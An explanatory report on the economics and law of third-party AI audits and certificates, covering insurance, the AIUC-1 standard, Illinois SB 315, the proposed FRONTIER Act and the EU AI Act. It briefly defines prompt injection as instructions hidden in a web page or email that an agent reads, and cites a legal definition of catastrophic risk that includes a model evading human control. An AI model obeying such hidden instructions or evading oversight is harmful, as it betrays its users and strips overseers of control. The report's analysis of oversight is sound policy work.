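Unlike TRUSTe, an insurer that covers Fernhill's customers against claims stands to lose its own money if an audit is wrong. Moreira Tomei and colleagues write that insurers can influence companies by charging risky ones more, refusing those that do not meet a minimum standard, and excluding certain losses from the policy. When premiums rose for commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, some owners installed new roofs and negotiated better rates. Cyber insurers likewise charge companies with weak security more, or turn them away.

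Suppose a supplier has a 4 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 million claim, or 2 per cent if it is accredited. The expected annual cost of claims is $40,000 without accreditation and $20,000 with it, so an insurer could take up to $20,000 off the premium of accredited suppliers. If accreditation in fact attracted the worse firms, the insurer would eventually notice from its claims and withdraw the discount, but this could take a while. With 500 policies in each group, the insurer would expect 10 claims a year from accredited suppliers and 20 from the others, and chance could plausibly explain a gap of that size.

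AI is also hard to insure. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that insurers often cannot see why a system behaves as it does, and that courts have not settled who is liable for many kinds of harm. The usual measures of fairness may not match the legal tests for discrimination. Many products also run on the same few underlying models, so one fault could lead to claims from hundreds of policyholders at once, unlike a fire, which usually damages only one insured building.

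Insurers care only about losses they may have to pay for, so a firm's unfairness to applicants who never sue may not affect its premium. Unless the law requires insurance, the riskiest firms can also go without it.

Some AI suppliers instead reassure customers by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover the customer's losses. An indemnity can meet the signalling condition without an auditor, because it costs much more for a firm that expects many claims than for one that expects few. But customers will believe the promise only if the supplier could afford to keep it. A small firm like Fernhill probably could not, so it has more reason than a large one to buy insurance or a certificate.

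### Investors and consumers

Investors seem to like the idea of responsible AI but feel unable to assess it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27 per cent thought they had in-house expertise, and 14 per cent, or about eight people, rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. An audit could supply the missing expertise. However, the survey was small, and investors who agree that good practices improve financial results might still not pay more for shares in a company that has them.

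Consumers know even less about what lies behind a label, but some evidence suggests they respond to one anyway. Edelman cites research on price-comparison websites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. Hundreds of firms renewed their TRUSTe seals each year, presumably because they found them worth the fee, which they could test by showing the seal to only some visitors. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people who saw accuracy labels chose bad AI systems much less often than people who didn't.

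Consumers may not be able to tell a strict label from a lax one. Bailey reports that the FTC called seals "persuasive to consumers" when it announced the TRUSTe case, and a seal can persuade people even if nobody has done the checks. If an employer's careers page carried a "certified AI" badge, many applicants would probably assume that somebody had tested the software for bias, even if the certificate covered only data security.

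### AIUC-1, a certificate tied to insurance

One new scheme tries to attract both business customers and insurers. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. These are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. At the launch, Fortune (2025) described a package of standards, audits and liability cover. AIUC's Rune Kvist compared the idea to car crash tests, which independent bodies, not carmakers, carry out, and the article noted that insurers had helped create them.

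The comparison is only partly convincing. A car insurer sells policies mainly to drivers, so it loses little if a carmaker dislikes its test results. But AIUC's customers are the companies whose agents it tests.

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls on safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society, according to the security executive Lenny Zeltser in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He explains that they address dangers older certificates do not cover, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, while AIUC-1 certification involves testing the agent itself, so a buyer may want a supplier to have both.

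For certification, an outside auditor reviews the company's policies and controls once a year, and AIUC attacks the agent to see whether it misbehaves. Schellman was the first approved auditor, and others have followed. The standards organisation BSI offers the review, which its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* calls the operational controls audit, and the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional approval.

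AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and, according to Sensiba, also updates the standard quarterly. Quarterly testing is a clear improvement on a yearly check, but Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results.

Zeltser raises further concerns about AIUC-1. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. The supplier also picks the auditor, and can pass some of the safety and society controls with documents alone. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. By contrast, outside bodies approve the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

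AIUC's founders answer that the insurance business keeps them honest, because they lose money if a certified agent causes a claim. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps. Suppose a weak agent has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $2 million claim. If AIUC bears the whole loss, certifying the agent costs it $100,000 on average, which is probably far more than it earns from the certificate. If it passes nine-tenths of the risk to other insurers, the average cost falls to $10,000, which may be less than the fee. The incentive disappears if the supplier buys the certificate but not the policy, or if the agent harms people who will never claim.

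In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, which also governs SOC 2. Their joint review combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and keeps the quarterly retests, according to Desai. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027. The partnership gives AIUC-1 the backing of an established profession, and buyers who already ask for SOC 2 reports could easily request the joint review too. But the partnership alone does not stop suppliers from choosing a narrow scope or a friendly auditor.

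Uptake is hard to judge because most of the public evidence is announcements by companies that passed. In August 2026, KPMG announced an AIUC-1 certificate for its product aIQ Capture after more than 900 technical tests (KPMG, 2026). KPMG told CFO Dive that the testers found no critical or major vulnerabilities. CFO Dive also names the AI coding companies Lovable and Cursor as certified. BlackLine, which makes finance software, followed in November (Bramwell, 2026). Suppliers can add the certificate to their entries in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance.

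These announcements suggest that some well-known firms consider AIUC-1 worth having, which is encouraging because adverse selection is worst when good firms stay away. They do not show that any customer has paid more for a certified agent or that any insurer has charged less to insure one. There is also no public sign of how many applicants failed. Zeltser thinks buyer demand would be the best reason for a supplier to seek the certificate, but sees some value in getting it early even without that demand.

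### A clearer signal or a misleading one

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think voluntary demand is weak because buyers have no clear signal of quality. Like the owners of good used cars in Akerlof's market, companies that spend heavily on safety and fairness cannot prove it. Publishing more information may not help, because a company that describes its product's weaknesses gives competitors and opposing lawyers material to use against it, while a rival that stays quiet avoids that risk.

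Papakonstantinou and colleagues tested whether existing schemes solve the problem by scoring ten of them, including laws, voluntary frameworks, a technical benchmark and consumer labels. Six schemes scored "none" for how well they signal quality to the market, three scored "partial", and one, a Swiss consumer label called the Digital Trust Label, scored "strong". The researchers also concluded that none of the ten requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it is supposed to serve. They think companies therefore aim only for the minimum standard.

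The scores, which do not cover AIUC-1, are the researchers' own judgments, and some seem harsh. ISO/IEC 42001 got "none" as a market signal, yet Amazon, Anthropic and KPMG have all publicised their certificates, presumably because they expect customers to notice. But the main complaint seems right, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not help a buyer decide which of two certified suppliers is better.

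The paper proposes tiered certification, modelled on the LEED rating for green buildings, which has four levels and doesn't require perfection in any single area. Fernhill might enter at the lowest tier with good safety tests and honest documentation. To move up, it would need evidence of benefits, such as employers making better hires or qualified applicants getting interviews they would previously have missed. The paper suggests ranking evidence about AI much as medicine does, from expert opinion up to randomised trials.

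Certifiers may have little reason to offer such a scheme. Edelman cites a theoretical result that, under general conditions, a certifier prefers to reveal only whether quality exceeds a minimum. Evidence of benefit is also expensive and slow to collect. If an employer's recruits do well, the cause may be Fernhill's software, a better human interviewer or a good year for graduates.

The researchers accept that certification may change little if buyers choose mainly on price, convenience or brand, so they propose building it into purchasing rules, investors' checks, insurance prices and regulation. Each step makes a certificate worth more to bad firms as well as good ones, which by the arithmetic above is safe only if the audit is hard to fool.

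Papakonstantinou and colleagues want more marks that are simple, recognised by the public and displayed by famous companies. TRUSTe had such a mark, but it was misleading. A weak audit that few people have heard of mostly wastes the auditee's money, but the same audit behind a popular label can lead buyers to choose worse products than they would have without it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also ask for independent oversight of certifiers and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. It would be wise to have both in place before promoting the label, because consistency checks alone would miss certifiers that are equally lax.

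Someone could also repeat Edelman's test on AI certificates by comparing how often certified and uncertified products of the same kind cause serious incidents. Certifiers would have to publish which version of each product they had certified, and for which use. Counting the incidents would be harder because, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, the United States has no standard, compulsory way to report AI failures. For now, the comparison would rely largely on voluntary reports, and careful companies might look worse because they report more.

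## Demand created by law: audit duties, liability benefits and public commitments

Customers, insurers and investors have little reason to pay for an audit of harms that fall on somebody else. A government can increase the number of audits by requiring them, offering audited companies an advantage in court, buying only from audited suppliers, or holding companies to promises they have published. The quality of those audits depends partly on what a company gains from a weak one.

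### What a weak audit is worth

Suppose a thorough audit of Fernhill's software would cost $100,000 and uncover a fault that takes $150,000 to repair, while a weak audit would cost $30,000 and miss the fault. If either audit satisfies the law, the weak one saves Fernhill $220,000. The expected penalty for a false pass must be at least that large to remove the incentive to choose the weak audit. A supervisor that rechecks one audit in ten, and always finds the fault, would need a fine of $2.2 million. If the law capped fines at $500,000, the supervisor would have to recheck 44 per cent of audits.

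The other kinds of legal demand add to this saving.

| Source of demand | What a favourable report brings | Extra gain from a weak audit |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to be audited | No fine for lacking an audit | A lower fee and no findings to repair or explain |
| Benefit in court | A better chance of defeating claims | Protection from claims over faults that a good audit would have found |
| Condition of public purchasing | Permission to sell to the government | Contracts that the product did not deserve |
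| Enforceable promise | Evidence that the company kept its word | Cover for a broken promise |

Public purchasing can make a false pass very valuable, because a supplier without the report loses the whole contract. If Fernhill expects $400,000 in profit from ranking applicants for a city government, it could rationally spend nearly that much to get a pass. Medicare's rule for hospitals sets this kind of condition, as does FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, in which suppliers have typically hired approved outside assessors. But a public buyer can choose the auditor itself, read the full report, question the auditor and turn down a supplier that barely passed. Purchasing conditions reach only companies that want public contracts, and small suppliers may find the audit too expensive for the sales it brings.

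A published promise becomes enforceable when a law prohibits misleading the public. The FTC relied on such a law in its case against TRUSTe over skipped checks. Companies can protect themselves by promising less, for example by saying that they "take safety seriously", which a court would struggle to verify, instead of saying that they test every release, which it could.

### The audit duty in Illinois

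Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law combines an audit duty with enforceable promises. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models and says that its law otherwise closely resembles those of California and New York.

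The audit duty applies to few companies. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" has trained or started to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Fernhill is far too small, and the employers that use its software do not train frontier models.

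SB 315 does not deal with fairness either. It concerns "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A model that unfairly denied 100,000 people a job interview would fall outside the definition.

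The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the main duties start on 1 January 2028. From then, each large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages risks from its own internal use of AI. The company must also hire an auditor every year, starting from the same date or from 90 days after it first meets the size threshold. An auditor who starts in January 2028 will have very little conduct under the framework to examine.

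The audit required by Illinois's AI safety law covers only compliance with Section 10, which contains the rules on the framework, the reports that accompany new models, the summaries of internal risks that go to the state's emergency management agency, and false statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit need not cover them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the law's obligations in general.

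The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods, evidence and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

SB 315 does not require the auditor to report whether a developer's models are safe enough, and it sets no maximum level of risk for the auditor to check against. Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that gives a beginner meaningful help with a biological weapon, and another promises to hold back only models that would let a beginner complete one. Both can pass if they keep their promises, even though the second developer's customers may face much more danger.

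A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes its voluntary promises binding but also penalises ambition, because an auditor can find more fault with precise commitments than with vague ones. The law limits this problem a little by listing ten subjects that every framework must address and by requiring developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, so they can't materially weaken a framework without explaining why in public.

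#### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must normally describe and justify each redaction.

State officials may see no more of the report than the public does. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, though the developer must keep a copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The law's drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, since they exempted any in the state's possession from public records requests. But the law provides no procedure for getting them.

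Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act does not itself let injured people sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws unchanged. For a company just above the threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate (AAL-2) audit of a frontier company to cost at least about that much.

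Even so, few companies are likely to skip the audit, because a missing report is easy to notice and the fines rise for repeat offenders. Buying a less thorough audit is a safer way to save money than skipping it. SB 315 requires auditors to be competent and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but it does not license them, and AI has no equivalent of the detailed standards that financial auditors follow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment of AI an open technical and policy challenge, and notes that there is little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and both claim to follow best practice.

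The law prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. It also prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result, such as a bonus for a pass, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

#### Objections to the law

Levi and colleagues report that the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, which they describe as an emerging patchwork of state laws. Companies could spend money on lawyers to reconcile slightly different definitions instead of making models safer. SB 315 partly addresses this objection by allowing Illinois to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equally strict requirements on incident reports and audits, which companies can then comply with instead. A company that chooses this option violates the Illinois law if it violates the federal requirements.

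DLA Piper says the three state laws are arguably an emerging national standard, because they are so similar and companies publish the resulting documents for everyone. The objection that state laws create a patchwork is therefore less convincing against the framework requirement than against the audit requirement, which California and New York do not have. But if other states copied the audit wording, one good annual audit could satisfy several of them. Virginia has ordered officials to study a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs).

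### A benefit in court

Under the liability approach, companies volunteer for an audit because it improves their legal position. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, argued for this approach in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, these developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over their customers' misuse of the models.

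Today, a developer sued over misuse has to persuade a court that it took reasonable care, and it may not know beforehand what a judge or jury will consider reasonable. Under Ball's plan, it would know in advance that following the certifier's requirements would protect it. The certifier could also revise its requirements faster than courts can build up precedents. Developers would have some reason to avoid a certifier that looked likely to lose its government authorisation, because its certificates would then lose their value.

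Fathom, a non-profit organisation that promotes IVOs, has proposed similar model legislation for states, and California's SB 813 was an early attempt to pass such a scheme. Under Fathom's model, a company that passes an IVO's examination is presumed to have taken reasonable care, though an injured person can try to rebut this. Connecticut approved a pilot in 2026 for up to five IVOs. Five is enough to compare how different auditors examine similar companies, but a short pilot is unlikely to show whether verified companies cause fewer rare disasters.

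#### How large the benefit should be

If the liability benefit is too large, it can lead a company to buy an audit instead of fixing a fault. Suppose a fault in Fernhill's software creates a 5 per cent chance of a $2 million court award over the next year, an expected cost of $100,000. Repairing the fault costs $70,000, so without any liability benefit Fernhill repairs it. Now suppose a weak audit costs $30,000 and brings complete immunity. Fernhill buys the audit and leaves the fault in place, which costs it $40,000 less than repairing it would, and people injured by the fault get no compensation.

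If the audit only halves the chance that Fernhill loses in court, the fee plus the expected award comes to $30,000 + $50,000 = $80,000, so the $70,000 repair is again cheaper. But if Fernhill's customers insist on an audit, it pays the $30,000 whether or not it repairs the fault, and the repair saves it only $50,000 in expected awards. So even a modest liability benefit can discourage repairs if the audit is weak.

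A liability benefit also appeals most to the companies that expect the most claims. Immunity from a $2 million award is worth $20,000 a year to a careful firm with a 1 per cent chance of paying it, and $200,000 to a careless firm with a 10 per cent chance. If an audit costs $60,000, only the careless firm applies. This is a more severe form of the adverse selection in TRUSTe's seal, because the careless firm's reward is ten times the careful firm's.

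As with voluntary certificates, a strict enough audit avoids the problem, so audit quality has to come before the size of the benefit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, takes the opposite approach to Ball's. It treats liability for severe harm as what gives a developer's other obligations their force, and opposes a "blanket safe harbor", meaning general protection from such claims.

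### Twenty-five years of children's privacy programmes

The United States has tried something similar to Ball's plan. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts the data that websites and apps may collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Since 2001, companies have been able to join private, FTC-approved "safe harbour" programmes. A member that follows its programme's guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's rule. The programmes must review every member at least once a year and depend on members' fees.

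A company that passes an audit it should have failed can still benefit from its certificate. The law protects only members that follow the guidelines, but the FTC considers a company's participation when it decides whether to investigate, and it can investigate only a small number of apps.

Reyes and colleagues (2018), in *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, tested 5,855 of the most popular free Android apps for children. They ran the apps on modified phones, with software imitating a child's taps and swipes, and recorded which personal data each app read and where it sent the data. About 57 per cent of the apps potentially violated COPPA, mostly because of third-party advertising and tracking code. Much of that code had settings for children's apps, but most developers did not use them or used them incorrectly.

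The sample included more than 200 apps that safe harbour programmes had certified, and these did little better than the rest. The researchers could see data leave the phone but not what the recipient did with it, which sometimes determines whether the transfer is legal. The certified apps may also have been worse before they joined. Still, a parent who chose a certified app would have gained little protection on average, whether because reviews were weak or because of the kind of developer that applied.

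The FTC was slow to act against the programmes it supervised. In January 2021, its staff warned one programme, run by the company Aristotle, that it might not be monitoring its members adequately. Aristotle withdrew, and in August the FTC removed it from the list of approved programmes, the first removal in 20 years. TRUSTe, which ran another programme, paid $100,000 in 2017 to settle New York's allegations that it had not properly checked children's websites for trackers. In 2025 the FTC tightened its rule to require programmes to publish lists of their members and report more to the agency.

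The COPPA programmes are a discouraging precedent for AI. Academics could check the certifiers' work without permission, because anyone can download an app and record its traffic. Outsiders cannot do the same with a frontier company's internal models. If a liability benefit for AI developers depends on an audit that only the auditor can see, a weak programme might last even longer than Aristotle's did.

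### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a stricter audit duty than the one in Illinois. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft. It would require third-party audits of frontier developers and override certain state AI laws. DLA Piper's *US Federal* (2026) reports that some groups quickly opposed it.

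Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a separate bill on frontier AI. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as part of the same broader plan. It went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September.

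The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have a yearly outside compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed IVO.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Bill in committee | Bill in committee |
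| Size of developer | Revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Main question | Did the developer follow the rules on frameworks and disclosure? | Did it follow its own framework? | Are its framework and practices adequate? |
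| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | A report at least every six months |
| Maximum penalty for having no audit | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |

The IVO assessment addresses the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which is that a developer can pass by keeping an easy promise. The IVO would send its report to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not easily hide a bad result. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the corrections are enough. If new information later invalidated a favourable finding, the IVO would have to report that within a week. Commerce could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings.

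If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. An honest auditor could therefore harm a developer far more than a fine would, which makes a lenient auditor much more valuable to the developer.

#### Difficulties with the bill

The criterion is vague. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose an IVO thinks a model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a million deaths, or ten deaths on average, and will speed up medical research. The probability is mostly guesswork, and another expert could reasonably estimate it to be a hundred times higher. Deciding whether the research justifies the danger is also a value judgment of the kind critics do not want private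 bodies to make.

The liability benefit in this part of the bill goes to the auditor. After a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, a licensed IVO could be sued only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which would have to be proved by clear and convincing evidence. The case for immunity is that a single catastrophe could bankrupt an auditor many times over, so few firms would enter the market without it. A merely careless IVO would pay victims nothing, but it could still lose its licence. Commerce must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out not to have adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it.

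The duty to hire an IVO would begin one year after Commerce licenses the first one with room for a client, so a shortage of auditors could delay it. If none qualifies, the duty would never start, and if only one does, every very large developer may have to use it. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry.

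Some critics, such as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), want a stricter bill. The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether a private market is needed at all. It argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. This is a serious objection, because the government saves no work by supervising five IVOs instead of five laboratories unless the IVOs have expertise that it cannot hire.

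A government could weaken its own assessments by not hiring enough staff to do them. The framework that the institute reviewed would require an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, before each release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline.

### The White House accord

The White House has chosen voluntary commitments for now. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to consider the findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms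 have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the accord's statement that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. In December the six companies also promised to hire their auditors by the end of the month.

Desai points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm to judge controls that the firm had helped to design. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits, and the public could not easily tell which had done better. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these rules. Desai also argues that technical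 evaluators know how models behave and traditional auditors know how to test a company's controls, but neither group has all the necessary skills.

A weak audit under the accord would not help a company in court, but the company could still use a favourable report to argue that Congress need not act. Supporters of voluntary promises can fairly reply that the promises took effect within months, while Illinois will not require an audit until 2028. Legislators might also learn from a few rounds of voluntary audits which requirements are practical.

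The promises may be more enforceable than they look. From January 2027, Illinois will prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a large developer falsely announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty, a risk that companies can reduce by saying little about their audits.

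#### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but wants binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation that would require frontier laboratories to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

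The waiting period would give auditors time that a market does not normally allow. If a company can release a model or use it for research as soon as it is ready, an auditor who needs two months causes an expensive delay, and the company has a reason to choose a quicker one. If every company has to wait anyway, a thorough audit adds less delay. Evaluators inside the company would also see how it uses models before release, although Edwards's warning about cultural capture applies to them.

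The plan is still a proposal. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The suspicion is that a leading company will support rules that it can afford and smaller rivals cannot. Amodei's company has an interest in the outcome. Size thresholds would spare most small companies, but the rules could still burden a rival that had just grown large enough to compete.

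### Self-assessment and outside assessment in the European Union

The EU AI Act imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" AI, but it creates less demand for auditors than one might expect. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so Fernhill would have to manage risks, check its data, keep records and enable human oversight before selling its software in the EU. It would then have to confirm that it had done so in a "conformity assessment", which the Act lets developers of hiring software carry out themselves.

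Outside assessment is the exception and applies mainly to two groups of products. The first is AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a medical device or a machine. It generally follows the existing rules for that product, which often require a "notified body", a private assessor that a national authority has designated. The second is biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. Developers can assess these systems themselves if they fully apply official European standards, but must use a notified body if they do not, or if no such standards exist.

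According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the different risks of AI in hiring, education or public services. This is a reasonable argument about timing, but auditors cannot gain much experience in areas where nobody has to hire them. The EU could wait a long time for the market to mature unless voluntary demand or another law creates work for them.

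Under self-assessment, Fernhill pays no audit fee and judges its own faults, so a weak audit costs it almost nothing. The chance that a public authority will later inspect the software discourages it from cheating. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. Fernhill must also repeat the assessment whenever it substantially modifies the software. This suits changing software better than New York's yearly audit does, although Fernhill would initially decide whether a change was substantial.

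The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the supporting standards were not ready. Under the proposal, the duties for uses such as hiring would apply from December 2027 at the latest. Industry groups had asked for more time, while civil society groups objected that a delay would leave people unprotected from systems already in use.

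The EU AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, but it does not require them to hire an auditor. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, promise to have independent outside evaluators assess these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception gives companies that would rather avoid outside evaluation an incentive to search less thoroughly for an evaluator. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

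## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under nearly all of these laws and promises, the audited company chooses its auditor and pays the fee. New York's employers do this, and frontier developers would do the same under Illinois's law, the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one example. In September, Anthropic said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and in the same announcement it said that pooled or government funding would be better.

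### What an honest report can cost the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client's fee may still be honest. Suppose Fernhill's auditor finds that the software fails a criterion, and can either report this or issue a false pass. Let F be the yearly fee, δ the discount factor (the value today of a dollar due in a year) and d the amount by which an honest report lowers the chance that Fernhill keeps the auditor. If Fernhill decides once, after this report, whether to keep the auditor for good, honesty costs the auditor

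L = d × F × δ/(1 − δ)

in expected future fees. The fraction is the sum of δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which is what a dollar a year, starting next year, is worth today. Let q be the chance that somebody detects a false pass, and P the penalty the auditor then suffers. A false pass is unprofitable if

q × P > L.

With a fee of $200,000 and a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent client is worth 9 × $200,000 = $1.8 million in future fees. If an honest report cuts the chance of keeping Fernhill by 50 percentage points, the expected loss L is $900,000. To deter a false pass, the penalty then has to exceed $18 million if a supervisor detects 5 per cent of false passes, or $3 million if it detects 30 per cent.

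These invented figures overstate the temptation in one respect, because the auditor pays its staff out of the fee. If only a fifth of the fee is profit, the two penalties fall to $3.6 million and $600,000. But an auditor who has already decided to pass Fernhill can skip much of the work, and that saving adds to the right-hand side of the inequality. Other clients may also avoid an auditor with a reputation for strictness.

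Heavy penalties have a practical limit, since an audit firm with $2 million in assets cannot pay an $18 million fine. Detecting more false passes or reducing L is more promising. If Fernhill has no influence over who audits it next year, d is zero and so is L.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether this works comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams need recertification every two years, no audit firm may serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files a false report can lose its certification. Even so, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements, because plants paid an average of about $480 for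 an audit, when the measurements and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant should have cost about $800.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. A lottery placed 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

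- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks on a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
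- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also visited some plants in the old system, where auditors did not expect them. The researchers could then compare how honest auditors were under the two systems.

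Under the old system, auditors reported about 84 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, while the back-checks found 56 per cent within it. The false reports clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particulates (soot and dust), 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the back-checks. In the back-checks, 59 per cent of particulate readings exceeded the limit.

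The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but did not end them. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

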